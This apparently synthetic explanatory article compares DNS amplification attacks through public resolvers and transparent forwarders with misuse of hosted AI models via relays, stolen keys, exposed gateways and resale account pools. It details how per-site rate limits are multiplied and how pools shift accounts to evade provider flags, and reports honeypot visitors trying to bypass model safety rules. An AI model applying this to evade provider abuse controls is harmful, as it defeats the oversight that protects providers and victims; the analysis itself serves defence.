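# Abuse through shared infrastructure: what attacks via public DNS resolvers predict about the misuse of hosted AI models

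## The basics of shared resolvers, hosted AI models and limits per client

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as google.com into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach one another. Most devices use a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names for clients, and a handful of large companies run resolvers that anyone in the world may use. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's machines and serves many customers over a network. The two services do very different work, but in both cases a few operators run systems that millions of people share, and they try to contain abuse partly by limiting how much each client can request.

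Attackers have long used public resolvers to send a victim far more traffic than they could send alone. Hosted models are also powerful and widely shared, and many requests reach them through other companies' computers, which hide the person who typed the request. Does the history of resolvers predict how people will misuse the models? Is a limit per client useful when the operator cannot tell who the client is? Both questions depend on what a request reveals about its sender and where the answer goes, so it helps to follow one request to a resolver and one to a model.

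### A lookup from a laptop

*Transparent DNS Forwarders* (Koch, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest lookup with sample addresses. A laptop at 7.7.7.7 needs the address of google.com, so it sends one packet to Google's public resolver at 8.8.8.8. The packet carries a destination (8.8.8.8), a source (7.7.7.7) and the query.

If the resolver has looked up the same name recently, it holds the result in a cache and can reply at once. Otherwise it works down the hierarchy of names. The root servers point it to the servers for .com, and those point it to the authoritative server for google.com, which holds the official records for that name. The authoritative server returns 142.251.209.142. The resolver sends this address in a packet to 7.7.7.7, so the laptop has sent one small packet and received one in reply.

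Many servers will do this for strangers. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a glossary of DNS terms in March 2024. The glossary defines an open resolver as one that processes queries from any client, or nearly any, and says the vast majority of them are probably misconfigured. Engineers tend to use the name "public resolver" only for those that are meant to be open, according to the glossary. Google's public resolver is free and requires no account, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

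Google announces the address 8.8.8.8 from many locations, a practice called anycast, and the network carries each query to a nearby one. Each location is called a site, or point of presence. Google lists among its sites nearly all of its core data centers and nearly all the points of presence at the edge of its network. A laptop in Frankfurt and a laptop in São Paulo can both send queries to 8.8.8.8 and reach different machines on different continents. Users get short delays and a service that rarely runs out of capacity, and no one machine handles all the traffic.

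### False addresses and large answers

In the lookup above, the resolver took the return address from the packet itself. DNS traditionally runs over the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which lets one computer send another a single packet with no prior exchange, and the sender fills in the source address. Sending a packet with a false source address is called spoofing. Google's *Security Benefits*, a guide to the threats its resolver faces, calls addresses "trivial for attackers to forge". A network operator can filter out packets whose source addresses do not belong on its network, which is called source-address validation. But *Forward to Hell?* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks that let spoofed packets through are still quite common.

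Suppose someone elsewhere sends the same query to 8.8.8.8 but writes 7.7.7.7 in the source field. As before, the resolver finds the answer and sends it to 7.7.7.7, which didn't ask for it this time. This is called reflection. The attacker spoofs the victim's address so that a third party's server sends its answers to the victim. The unwanted packets come from Google's address and don't contain the attacker's. One stray answer is harmless, but a large enough stream fills the victim's connection and crowds out other traffic.

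Reflection becomes much more useful to an attacker when the answers are larger than the questions. The amplification factor is the size of a response divided by the size of the request that triggered it. Koch and colleagues base their calculations on a request of 70 bytes and a response of 2,800 bytes:

2,800 ÷ 70 = 40

A thousand such requests total 70 kilobytes, and their answers, which all go to the victim, total 2.8 megabytes. This 40-fold amplification is a cautious figure. Earlier work cited by Koch and colleagues found that 40 to 60 was achievable, and more than 80 in some cases where the owners of a name were replacing the cryptographic keys that sign its records. Signatures make answers long, whereas the answer to the plain lookup of google.com is one short number and would amplify very little.

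Google writes that open resolvers like its own attract this kind of abuse because they have high capacity and high reliability, and can produce larger responses than a typical authoritative server.

### A request to a hosted model

Hosted models have reached a similar scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Earlier in the year, OpenAI reported that its programming interface, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, was handling more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. When people log in to ChatGPT, OpenAI can tie what they type to an account, but requests through the programming interface pass through another company's software first.

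When a user asks a cookery app about a failed sauce, for example, the app sends the question to the app company's server. That server forwards it to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the company's account. The provider checks the key, runs the model, charges the account and returns the text to the company's server, which passes it to the user's phone.

Requests go through the company's server to protect its key. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells customers to route every request through their own server and never to put a key in a mobile app or web page, where a stranger could extract it and make requests at the customer's expense. This advice is sound, but it means that the provider receives the app company's key and network address, and nothing in the request has to identify the cook.

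The app company's server is therefore a relay, meaning any intermediary that passes requests to the shared service, whether or not its owner knows. Several kinds of relay are used with AI models, and this is the most ordinary. DNS has relays too. Recursive forwarders put their own address on a query and carry the answer back, while transparent forwarders leave the client's address in place, so the answer bypasses them. The app company's server resembles a recursive forwarder in how it handles requests and answers.

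Providers would like to know more about the people behind a relay. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends but does not require that app companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. It advises companies to create the string by hashing (scrambling) the user's name or email address, so that OpenAI receives no personal details.

An app company that doesn't send OpenAI an identifier for each user risks losing access to the model for all of them. Under checks introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI sorts incoming requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk range, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible, which it may currently do over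 suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. But it still relies on the app company to supply the identifiers, and has to ask the company to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

In ordinary API use, the provider deals only with its customer, the company that holds the key. In some partner apps, however, OpenAI lets people sign in with their ChatGPT accounts and use their own plan's allowance, so it knows whose account it is serving.

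### What a rate limit counts

A rate limit caps how much one counted source may request in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives the example of 60 requests a minute, which the company might enforce as one request a second. Anthropic uses the token bucket method, in which "tokens" are permits rather than pieces of text.

A limit per client can work like a bucket that holds at most five permits and gains one every second. Each request uses up one permit. A client that sends one request a second always has a permit available. A client that sends fifteen at once when the bucket is full gets five answers and ten refusals, and has to wait a second before another request will pass. If the bucket starts full, at most 5 + *t* requests can get through in *t* seconds. For a client that never pauses, that is 65 in the first minute and 60 in each minute after that.

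Operators often apply several caps at once. OpenAI describes a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty very short requests use up the request cap and leave nearly all of the token cap unused.

An operator with more than one client needs a bucket for each, so every request needs a mark that shows which bucket to draw from. That mark is the counted source, which is whatever a rate limit counts by, such as an internet address, an API key or an account. It stands in for a person or a company, but the two don't always match one to one, so the limit can be too loose or too strict. If each account is capped at 60 requests a minute, someone with three accounts can send 180 a minute, while 300 people who share one account can each send an average of only one request every five minutes.

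Google's public DNS resolver counts queries by IP address and, by default, may throttle any address that sends more than 1,500 a second. That limit is generous for a household, but some internet providers put many households behind one shared address. If 10,000 homes share an address and each sends one query every five seconds at the busiest time of day, Google receives 2,000 queries a second from what looks like one client, even though each home's use is normal. Google suggests that the provider request a higher limit or, where devices have their own addresses, let them query Google directly.

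In a reflection attack, the source address on the packets is the victim's, so counting queries by address reveals nothing about the attacker, but it does cap what a resolver will send to one target. Google has each of its servers limit three things for each client address: the number of queries per second, the average bandwidth, and the average amplification factor. When an address stays over the bandwidth or amplification limit, the server may drop queries or send back only a small reply. One such reply is an empty answer with a flag that signals the client to retry over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which requires the two machines to exchange packets before any data flows. A genuine client can complete this exchange and will usually get its answer, but a sender with a forged address cannot, because the packets it needs go to the victim.

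*On misusing transparent DNS forwarders For amplification attacks* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, from the same research group as *Forward to Hell?*, also recommends limits by address. It observes that a resolver often has no need to allow thousands of requests a second from the same source. But such limits can hurt the victim of an attack if it also uses Google's resolver, because its real queries count toward the same limit as the forged ones. Google accepts that it cannot refuse service to any address for long.

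Providers of hosted models count usage by customer. Anthropic and OpenAI set limits for each organization. OpenAI also sets limits for each project within an organization, but states that none apply to individual users. A cooking app with a million users therefore counts as one customer. OpenAI advises app companies to set usage limits for their own users, which leaves those companies to track each user's usage.

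Because the customer has an account, the provider can also base limits on spending and past behavior. Anthropic's standard limits for its model Claude Fable 5.2 range from 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute depending on the customer's tier, and the tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. New organizations may start below the lowest standard limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. Anthropic also limits how fast an organization's use of a model can grow from one minute to the next. By comparison, Google's default limit for an anonymous address works out to 90,000 queries a minute, free of charge.

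### Proof of the sender and the path of the answer

DNS over UDP accepts a request without proof of who sent it, so an attacker who knows a victim's address can put it on a query as the source. The provider of a hosted model, however, rejects any request that lacks a valid key, so an attacker cannot send requests on a company's account just by knowing its name.

However, a key shows only that the sender has it, and the sender may have stolen it. OpenAI warns that anyone with a compromised key can use up the account's quota and run up charges. Customers can reduce this risk by listing the network addresses they use, and OpenAI then rejects requests from any other address, even those with a valid key. The provider can also cancel a stolen key and contact the account's owner, whereas an operator who finds spoofed packets arriving at a resolver has only the victim's address to work with.

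DNS reflection and model misuse also differ in where the answer goes. A reflected DNS answer goes to the victim, and the attacker has no use for it because the harm comes from the volume of traffic and the content hardly matters. A model's answer returns to whoever sent the request, and someone who misuses a model usually wants to read or use that answer, unless the aim is only to run up a bill or clog the service. If the request came through a relay, the provider can only send the answer back to the relay, whose operator must then match it to the user who asked. The operator can therefore tell users apart, at least for a moment, even when the provider does not.

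## How attacks through public DNS resolvers gain their size

In 2014, more than 25 million devices would resolve or forward DNS requests from anyone on the internet. By 2026, the number had fallen to 1.4 million, according to an article on APNIC's blog. This decline leaves attackers with fewer machines to reflect traffic from.

Transparent forwarders have hardly declined in number. A 2014 survey found about 600,000 of them, roughly 2% of all open DNS devices. *Transparent Forwarders* (Nawrocki, Koch and colleagues, 2021) counted 563,000, or 26%, and Koch and colleagues found about 530,000 at the end of 2024, roughly 30%. Most of them pass requests to Google or Cloudflare. Attackers have therefore lost most of the small machines they could once use, but they can still reach the largest resolvers indirectly through these forwarders.

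Anyone can query those resolvers directly, of course. The indirect routes matter because of the way operators limit traffic.

### What response rate limiting counts

The main defense on DNS servers, response rate limiting, dates from 2012, when Vixie and Schryver described it in *DNS Response Rate Limiting (DNS RRL)*. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops the DNS server program BIND, was already using the method. ISC's *A Quick Introduction to Response Rate Limiting* explains that a server cannot recognize a single forged packet, but that hundreds of packets a second from very similar addresses, all asking for the same information, are very probably part of an attack.

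The server counts how often it has sent each answer to each client network. Vixie and Schryver count by network, by default a block of 256 neighboring addresses, to protect the victim's whole network from the flood. They count answers rather than questions because many different questions can have the same answer. For example, an attacker could ask for thousands of names that don't exist, and the server would reply each time that there is no such name.

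By default, the server sends a network the same answer at most five times a second. Above that rate it drops queries, but it still answers a random share in full and sends others a truncated reply that prompts a retry over TCP. These replies give the victim's own queries, which arrive mixed in with the forged ones, some chance of an answer.

Such a low threshold is practical for an authoritative server because its usual clients are recursive resolvers, which cache answers and so rarely need the same one twice in a second. Most applications on laptops and phones keep no cache, so they ask a recursive resolver for the same names repeatedly. Vixie and Schryver concluded that their method did not suit recursive resolvers, and they left deliberately open ones out of its scope. According to ISC's later documentation, the method will work on a recursive resolver but is more likely to block genuine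 clients there, and ISC considers it better to restrict who can use the server.

A public resolver cannot follow that advice because it exists to serve everyone. This helps explain why Google's default limit is so much looser, at 1,500 queries a second for a single address. Google counts all queries, while the 2012 method counts only repeats of one answer, so the two limits are not directly comparable. Even so, a flood that would quickly hit the limit on a well-configured authoritative server could pass through a public resolver without being limited.

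ISC reports, without giving figures, that operators of large authoritative servers saw huge reductions in traffic and load after they turned the method on, with minimal effect on legitimate users. Many operators never turned it on. Koch and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which only 10% of authoritative servers used rate limiting.

The 2012 method shares a weakness with Google's limits. In a reflection attack, both count traffic against the victim's address. *A Quantitative Study of the Deployment of DNS* describes the counted address as "presumably a victim of reflection". The attacker can therefore send the next forged query to a second server, where the victim's count starts from zero.

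Vixie and Schryver predicted that an attacker would have to find servers without limits or else spread the queries over many servers. Google says that when an attack runs through thousands of open resolvers, each one handles only a small fraction of the traffic, and its operator may see no clear sign of abuse.

### Filtering at the sender's network

Limits on servers reduce the harm from forged packets but don't stop anyone from sending them. CZ.NIC's *Rate limiting*, part of the Czech domain registry's documentation for its DNS software, states that such forgery can't be prevented without worldwide source-address validation. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) set out this technique as a best practice for the whole internet.

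An internet provider knows which addresses belong to its network, so its routers can discard any outgoing packet whose source address isn't among them. The routers can also use their routing tables to check whether a packet with that source address could plausibly arrive from that direction. If a computer in Frankfurt sends a packet with the source address 7.7.7.7, and that address belongs to a network in São Paulo, a router in Frankfurt that makes either check will drop the packet before it reaches any resolver.

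*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this outbound filtering from inbound filtering, which discards forged packets as they enter a network. Operators neglect outbound filtering partly because it mostly protects other networks, whereas inbound filtering protects their own.

In March and April 2025, the same research group tested 3,310 networks and found that 84.2% did not filter outbound traffic (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *OSAVRoute*). The researchers had no access to these networks, so they relied on misconfigured devices inside them that emitted packets with outside source addresses, and traced how far those packets traveled. They could therefore test only networks that contained such a device. Carefully run networks are probably less likely to contain one, so the share for the internet as a whole may be lower than 84.2%.

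The filters that did exist were often coarse. Nearly all of them stopped forged packets within two network hops of the sender, but the most common kinds accepted any source address from the sender's own block of 256 to 1,024 addresses. Someone behind such a filter could still forge a neighbor's address, but not the address of a victim outside the block.

### Forwarders that never carry the answer

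The misconfigured devices in that test were transparent forwarders. To see how they differ from recursive forwarders, suppose a laptop at 7.7.7.7 sends a query to a forwarder at 1.2.3.4, which uses Google's resolver at 8.8.8.8.

With a recursive forwarder, Google receives the query from the forwarder's address, 1.2.3.4, and sends the answer there. The forwarder has to store the query's original source address, 7.7.7.7, so that it can pass the answer on.

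With a transparent forwarder, the query Google receives appears to come directly from the laptop. Google therefore sends the answer directly to the laptop, and the forwarder doesn't need to keep a record of the query.

The difference hardly matters to someone looking up a name, but it does in a reflection attack, where 7.7.7.7 is a victim who sent no query and the answer may be 40 times as large as the query. If the forwarder is recursive, that answer passes in and out through the forwarder's own connection, which may be a household broadband line. If the forwarder is transparent, the answer goes directly from Google's network to the victim. Google also counts the query against 1.2.3.4 if the forwarder is recursive and against the victim if it is transparent.

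A transparent forwarder can do this only in a network that doesn't filter outgoing packets. Every query it passes on for an outsider carries a source address from another network, so outbound filtering would block it at the network's edge.

Researchers long speculated about why these devices exist. Wang and colleagues compared the packets entering and leaving them and found that essentially only the destination and a hop counter had changed. This suggests that the cause is address translation, a router function that redirects traffic, rather than faulty DNS software. One network operator told them that customers had asked for all DNS traffic to go to a public resolver, so he wrote a rule to redirect it but forgot to restrict the rule to those customers. His router then redirected queries from anyone.

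Koch and colleagues doubt that operators are always to blame. They report that devices they identified offered no way to set such a rule by hand, which implies that the manufacturer shipped them that way.

Very few people were looking for transparent forwarders. An engineer first described them on a network operators' mailing list in 2013, and the first systematic study came eight years later. In that study, Nawrocki and colleagues set up one ordinary open resolver and two devices that behaved like transparent forwarders. They then waited for scans from Censys, Shadowserver and Shodan, three well-known projects that search the internet for open services. All three projects probed all three devices, but each found only the resolver.

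This happened because the projects recorded which address had replied without checking which one they had probed. When a scanner probes thousands of transparent forwarders that use Google's public resolver, every reply comes from 8.8.8.8, and the scanner records a single device. Nawrocki and colleagues received 314,000 replies from that address in one scan.

National cybersecurity teams rely on Shadowserver's data to find open DNS devices in their own countries, so their lists left out the transparent forwarders. This may partly explain why the number of transparent forwarders held steady while the other devices disappeared.

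### How much one router can add

Koch and colleagues measured the advantage of transparent forwarding in a laboratory. They connected a small router, of a type their scans had found in use, to their own DNS client and server, and limited its link to 100 Mbit/s. As a recursive forwarder, the router ran out of resources at 1.5 Mbit/s of queries, which produced about 50 Mbit/s of traffic at the simulated victim. As a transparent forwarder, the same router produced up to 320 Mbit/s, about six times as much.

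They also calculated what two routers could do in theory, and those figures are much higher. For the small router they assumed a top speed of about 64,000 packets a second, based on the manufacturer's figures, and a connection that can send 50 Mbit/s. With queries of 70 bytes, a transparent forwarder at top speed sends

64,000 × 70 × 8 ≈ 35.8 million bits a second

which fits within the connection. The answers are 40 times as large, so the victim receives about 1.43 Gbit/s. A recursive forwarder would have to send those answers through its own connection, which stops at 50 Mbit/s. The ratio between the two is about 29.

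The second router is a powerful model for large company networks, with a 1 Gbit/s connection. As a transparent forwarder, it can fill that connection with queries and trigger 40 Gbit/s of answers. As a recursive forwarder, it can fill the same connection with answers, so the victim receives 1 Gbit/s. The ratio equals the amplification factor of 40 because the connection is the bottleneck in both cases and the answers are 40 times the size of the queries.

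The advantage is much smaller when the bottleneck is the router's processor. A recursive forwarder handles three packets for each lookup, because the large answer arrives in two pieces, whereas a transparent one handles only the query, so the advantage is about threefold. The laboratory result of six is much closer to this figure than to 29, because the real router reached its limit at 320 Mbit/s, far below the calculated 1.43 Gbit/s. The ratios of 29 and 40 are therefore best read as upper limits. They rely on the manufacturer's figures, ignore all other traffic on the router, and assume that the resolver will answer every query.

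### What the weekly scans found

Since 2021 the group has scanned the public IPv4 address space every week. Each probe asks for a name that the researchers control, and their own authoritative server answers with the address of the machine that contacted it. They then compare three addresses: the one they probed, the one that replied, and the one that contacted their server. If all three match, the probed device is a recursive resolver. If the probed address replied but a different machine contacted the server, the probed device is a recursive forwarder. If the reply came from an address they hadn't probed, the probed device is a transparent forwarder. The answer also contains a fixed record, so they can discard replies that something altered on the way, as China's national firewall often does.

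The number of transparent forwarders fell from about 620,000 to 530,000 during 2024. Around 67% of them used Google's resolver and 9% used Cloudflare's, so how those two companies handle forged queries matters more than how anyone else does. Brazil had 31% of the forwarders and India 24%. The other 45% were spread over 173 countries.

These figures count addresses, and there are probably fewer devices. Koch and colleagues found 567 blocks of 256 addresses in which every address behaved as a transparent forwarder, and these blocks made up 27% of the total. A single router with a misconfigured rule could account for a whole block.

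The researchers could identify the hardware of only 2.5% of the devices. About three-quarters of those were routers from one manufacturer, ranging from home equipment to powerful routers for the core of a network. Several hundred of the identified devices were video recorders for security cameras.

Around 12% of the forwarders led to resolvers that were supposed to be private. Some internet providers run a resolver for their own customers and block outside queries to it with a firewall at the edge of the network. A query to a forwarder inside the network gets past this firewall because it isn't addressed to the resolver. The forwarder then sends the query to the resolver, which answers because it has no second check of its own. The group found 25,000 to 30,000 of these shielded resolvers in about 1,900 networks.

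Almost 2,800 shielded resolvers still answered at more than 2,900 queries a second, close to the fastest rate in the test. Koch and colleagues multiply these numbers by the size of a large answer to get 180 Gbit/s of possible attack traffic, which they call a lower bound. That seems too confident, because they measured the rate with small answers, and their own data suggest that many shielded resolvers would not send large ones. Only about 24% supported the signed records that make answers long, compared with 65% of the open resolvers.

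### One host and ten forwarders

The large public resolvers do have limits, and the paper's most important experiment tested whether those limits hold when queries arrive through forwarders. As a baseline, Koch and colleagues first queried the resolvers directly from Brazil, Germany and India on four days in November 2024 and averaged the results. Google's main resolver returned about 1,744 responses a second to Germany, 2,170 to Brazil and 1,608 to India.

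These rates are somewhat above Google's published default limit of 1,500. They are compatible with it because Google allows short bursts above the limit, and the researchers held each rate for no more than two seconds.

They then sent queries from a single host through ten transparent forwarders, each in a different country and all using Google's main resolver. Together, the forwarders drew 24,815 responses a second, about 14 times the German baseline. The experiment also worked with the public resolvers run by Cloudflare and OpenDNS, though the gains were smaller.

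| Public resolver | Responses per second, queried directly from Germany | Forwarders used | Responses per second through forwarders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (8.8.8.8) | 1,744 | 10 | 24,815 | 14.2 |
| Cloudflare (1.1.1.1) | 822 | 8 | 6,002 | 7.3 |
| OpenDNS (208.67.222.222) | 733 | 7 | 5,660 | 7.7 |

The gain comes from anycast. One computer that queries 8.8.8.8 directly will normally reach the same site each time, so it can get no more than that site's limit. Queries sent through forwarders in Brazil and India enter Google's network near those countries and so reach different sites. Each site appears to keep its own count of queries from the address on the packet. If ten sites each allow 1,500 queries a second from that address, the service as a whole allows 15,000.

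The ten forwarders produced a gain of 14, rather than ten, because the limits differ between sites. Each forwarder drew about 2,480 responses a second on average, well above the German rate. In their conference slides, Koch and colleagues put Google's limits at 500 to 3,000 queries a second, depending on the location, and in the paper they suggest that Google adjusts them to the load at each site. The gain therefore depends partly on the baseline. It would be about 11 against the Brazilian rate and about 15 against the Indian rate.

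The paper uses the number 14 for two different comparisons. Its list of contributions states that transparent forwarders can cause over 14 times as much traffic at a victim as recursive forwarders can, but the data don't support this. The laboratory test of that comparison gave a factor of about six, and the calculations gave 29 and 40. The tables do support the number for a comparison between one host that uses ten forwarders and one host that queries a single site directly. The slides use it only in this sense.

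This factor also differs in kind from the amplification factor, which gives an attacker more bytes for each query. Spreading queries over many sites raises the limit on how many the resolver will answer, but an attacker must still send 14 times as many queries to get 14 times as many responses. Without forwarders, an attacker would need computers in many regions to get the same effect, usually a network of hijacked machines. By the paper's estimate, which assumes that the German rate applies everywhere, matching the ten forwarders would take 14 such computers.

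### What the experiment could not test

Koch and colleagues kept their tests small to avoid harming anyone. They used at most ten forwarders at once, and only one per country to avoid overloading smaller regions. When they probed the limits of individual resolvers, they stopped at 3,000 queries a second. They regard their results as a lower bound on what is possible.

However, the results may overstate the danger in one respect. The researchers requested only ordinary address records, which produce small answers, while a real attack would use large ones. Small answers would hardly test Google's limits on bandwidth and amplification. The experiment shows that one host can draw almost 25,000 small answers a second from Google, but it is uncertain whether Google would send large answers at a similar rate.

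One large DNS provider, which the paper doesn't name, told the researchers that it applies a global limit, counted across all the sites in its anycast network. They could not check this without sending far more traffic than they considered ethical. They encountered only local limits, but their tests would not have triggered a global limit set above the rates they reached. This evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the limit exists or how high it is.

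The rates are also uncertain. Google's limits in India and Brazil changed from one day to another. When responses stopped, the researchers could not always tell whether the resolver had refused the queries or the forwarder had lost them.

### Remedies and their results so far

Koch and colleagues recommend that network operators filter outgoing packets or make the equivalent check against their routing tables. Either measure makes a transparent forwarder useless to an attacker, because the forged queries never leave the forwarder's network. They also advise operators of shielded resolvers to put firewall rules on the resolver itself, not only at the edge of the network.

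They also advise companies that run public resolvers to set strict limits at each site and monitor across all sites for anomalies, according to their slides. In the paper, they further recommend limits that don't depend on the source address, though they concede that the right threshold for these would be even harder to choose.

A less drastic option would be to keep counting by address but add up the counts from all sites. This would have removed the gain in the ten-forwarder test, because every query carried the same source address. But it would be worse for victims who use the same resolver, because their own queries could then fail even at a site that had received few of the attack's queries.

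The researchers also contacted network operators and national security offices to get the forwarders removed, and found that most of the operators had never heard of transparent forwarders. One large European internet provider corrected its firewall rules as a result. According to the paper, this effort removed about 280,000 forwarders and reduced the potential for attacks by more than 30%. In the slides and the APNIC article, the number removed is given as more than 250,000.

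The net decline is much smaller than that. The 2021 study found 563,000 transparent forwarders and the scans at the end of 2024 found 530,000, so new ones have presumably appeared almost as fast as operators fixed the old ones. The APNIC article, from February 2026, describes the number as level over the past five years. Koch and colleagues say they published their results partly because progress through private contacts had slowed. They wanted to reach more of the operators who could fix the problem, and accepted that attackers might also learn from the paper.

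## The relays that stand between users and AI models

Most network operators that run transparent forwarders don't know they do. Some AI relays are also accidental, but others are businesses that charge for their service. A company that learns it has an exposed server will usually close it. A warning is less likely to work on a reseller, which already knows what its server does.

Researchers and companies have publicly described several kinds of relay:

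| Relay | Does the owner know that outsiders use it? | What the model's provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| App company's server | Yes, they are its customers | The company's key, from its usual network address |
| Company with a stolen key | No | The company's key, often from an unfamiliar address |
| Exposed gateway | No | The company's key, from its usual address |
| Support chatbot that answers anything | No | The company's key, from its usual address |
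| Account pool | Yes | Many accounts that appear unrelated |
| Reseller | Yes | The accounts of whichever pool it uses |

An owner who knows about a relay may still lack permission to run it. Providers allow app companies to serve their own customers, but most of the resellers and pools described below break the providers' terms.

### Companies that relay without knowing it

A thief who copies a company's API key can make requests on the company's account without going through its machines. The company is a relay only in that its account stands between the thief and the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

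Companies that use several models often run a gateway, a server that receives requests from all their applications, adds the provider's key to each one and forwards it. The applications then don't need their own keys, and the company can track its spending in one place. But the gateway has to store all the keys, so outsiders who break into it can copy them. If outsiders can reach the gateway without a password, they can also send their own requests through it.

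In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three AI systems that companies had left exposed to the internet: a gateway, a document-search system and a workflow automation tool. The attackers took the gateway's keys to outside models, along with records of the keys it had issued to its own users. On the document-search system, they planted code that copied each new key as someone entered it. On the workflow tool, they searched neighboring programs for passwords and keys.

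The attackers also set up cryptocurrency mining on the gateway and the workflow tool, so they wanted the machines' computing power as well as the credentials. Microsoft doesn't report what happened to the keys afterward, so its cases show how a company could become a relay, but not that these three did. Three cases are also little evidence of how common such break-ins are.

A support chatbot can become a relay without any break-in. If a shop's chatbot is meant to answer questions about orders but will also write software or solve physics problems, an outsider can send it that work and the shop will pay for it. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer, describes such a case in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). Abusers of a gateway product he was working on first opened many accounts to collect free credit, then moved on to the company's support chatbot.

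### What visitors did at decoy servers

In late October 2026, Lenhard's team put 14 decoy servers on the internet to measure how many people look for exposed AI systems. Each server imitated a common program for running or routing AI models and appeared to lack a password. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the first malicious request arrived within five hours and that the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks.

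Few of these visitors used the models. In about three-quarters of the requests, they only checked which models a server offered, which version of the software it ran or whether it was working. In another 14% or so, they looked for passwords and configuration files or tried to exploit unrelated software. Lenhard counts 630 addresses from which visitors used a model without permission and 32 from which they tried to bypass its safety rules or extract its instructions, together about 6% of all addresses.

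Many who did send prompts were testing the model. The most common type of prompt was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a canned answer would fail. Others asked the model to name itself. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. A reseller would want to run such checks before routing customers to a server, but so would anyone hoping to use it for free.

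The decoys measure interest in exposed servers. They can't show how many real companies have left a server open, and some of the 11,312 addresses may belong to research projects like those that scan for open DNS resolvers. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection to AI businesses and uses the decoys to collect data for it, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Other security companies have recorded similar activity. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*, GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. In some of them, attackers looked for misconfigured relays to commercial models. Techzine reports that Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions in December and January. Pillar linked these to a supply chain of three connected groups that found exposed systems,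 checked that they worked and made money from the access. Some of the access being sold therefore runs through relays whose operators don't know they are providing it.

### Why people buy from resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and developers there cannot use OpenAI's API directly. Many buy access from a reseller instead. The customer sends a request to the reseller's server abroad, which forwards it through an account that the provider accepts and returns the answer. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that Chinese developers call such a server a transfer station.

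This business operates fairly openly. Resellers advertise on public websites and take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026). The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, by one occupant's count, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models.

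Some intermediaries sell access to many models with the providers' agreement. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from "shadow APIs", which sell access to commercial models in places where the provider does not, use their own credentials rather than the customer's, and don't publish how they route requests.

To find such services, the researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences on AI and language processing. They identified 92 projects with public code that used hosted models, and 21 of these sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the same web addresses, repeating the search until they found no new services. In total, they found 17 services and 187 research papers that used them.

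Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. This method favors services popular with academics because it relies on customers who publish their code, but it does show that many customers had ordinary reasons for using a relay.

Qian makes the same point about the wider market, whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies. She argues that American accounts are wrong to present relays as a tool that a few Chinese AI companies designed for copying models. Those companies may well use relays, but she describes a much larger trade that exists without them.

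Some Chinese authorities are also wary of the trade. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers that gray-market relays could expose private information and feed illegal trade in data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). AI services in China need official registration, but Qian found that most transfer stations operate without it and go unpunished.

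### The four layers of the resale market

Lenhard describes a supply chain with four layers. At the top, merchants sell payment cards and accounts they have registered in bulk. Below them, account pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection. When a provider flags one account, the pool moves its requests to another. Resellers then add billing, customer support and a Chinese-language website, and compete on price. Their customers are mostly developers and small companies, though some larger buyers collect answers to train other models.

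The layers overlap, and many operators run both a pool and a resale business. Qian gives a similar account and adds that hardly anyone controls the whole chain. A provider can therefore shut down one operator without affecting the merchants who supplied that operator's accounts, and a replacement can start within hours.

Prices are often extremely low. Lenhard's example is a package that gives the buyer $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan:

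425 yuan ÷ $3,333 ≈ 0.13 yuan for each dollar of credit

Each dollar of usage costs the buyer 0.13 yuan, or roughly two cents at about seven yuan to the dollar, which is a discount of about 98%. The whole package costs around $60. The article misstates this result as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would mean that the buyer paid almost eight times the official price.

This package is unusually cheap, but not by much. Lenhard tracks 49 relays, and the median discount is 97.8% at the cheapest and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest. Qian gives a more typical price of one yuan (about 14 cents) per dollar of usage, a discount of about 86%. But *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined a non-random sample of 20 relays, and half of them charged at least as much as the official service. Customers of those relays may be paying for convenience, or for models they cannot get otherwise.

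A relay can sell access below the official price only if it pays less than that for its own supply. Some of that supply comes from free trial credit, unused allowances and discounts meant for schools or companies. Operators also divide flat-price subscriptions among several customers, because a heavy user can get far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the programming interface. Other accounts are paid for with stolen cards, or their owners dispute the charges after using the service. Qian says it is hard to verify how much of the supply comes from stolen or fraudulent cards.

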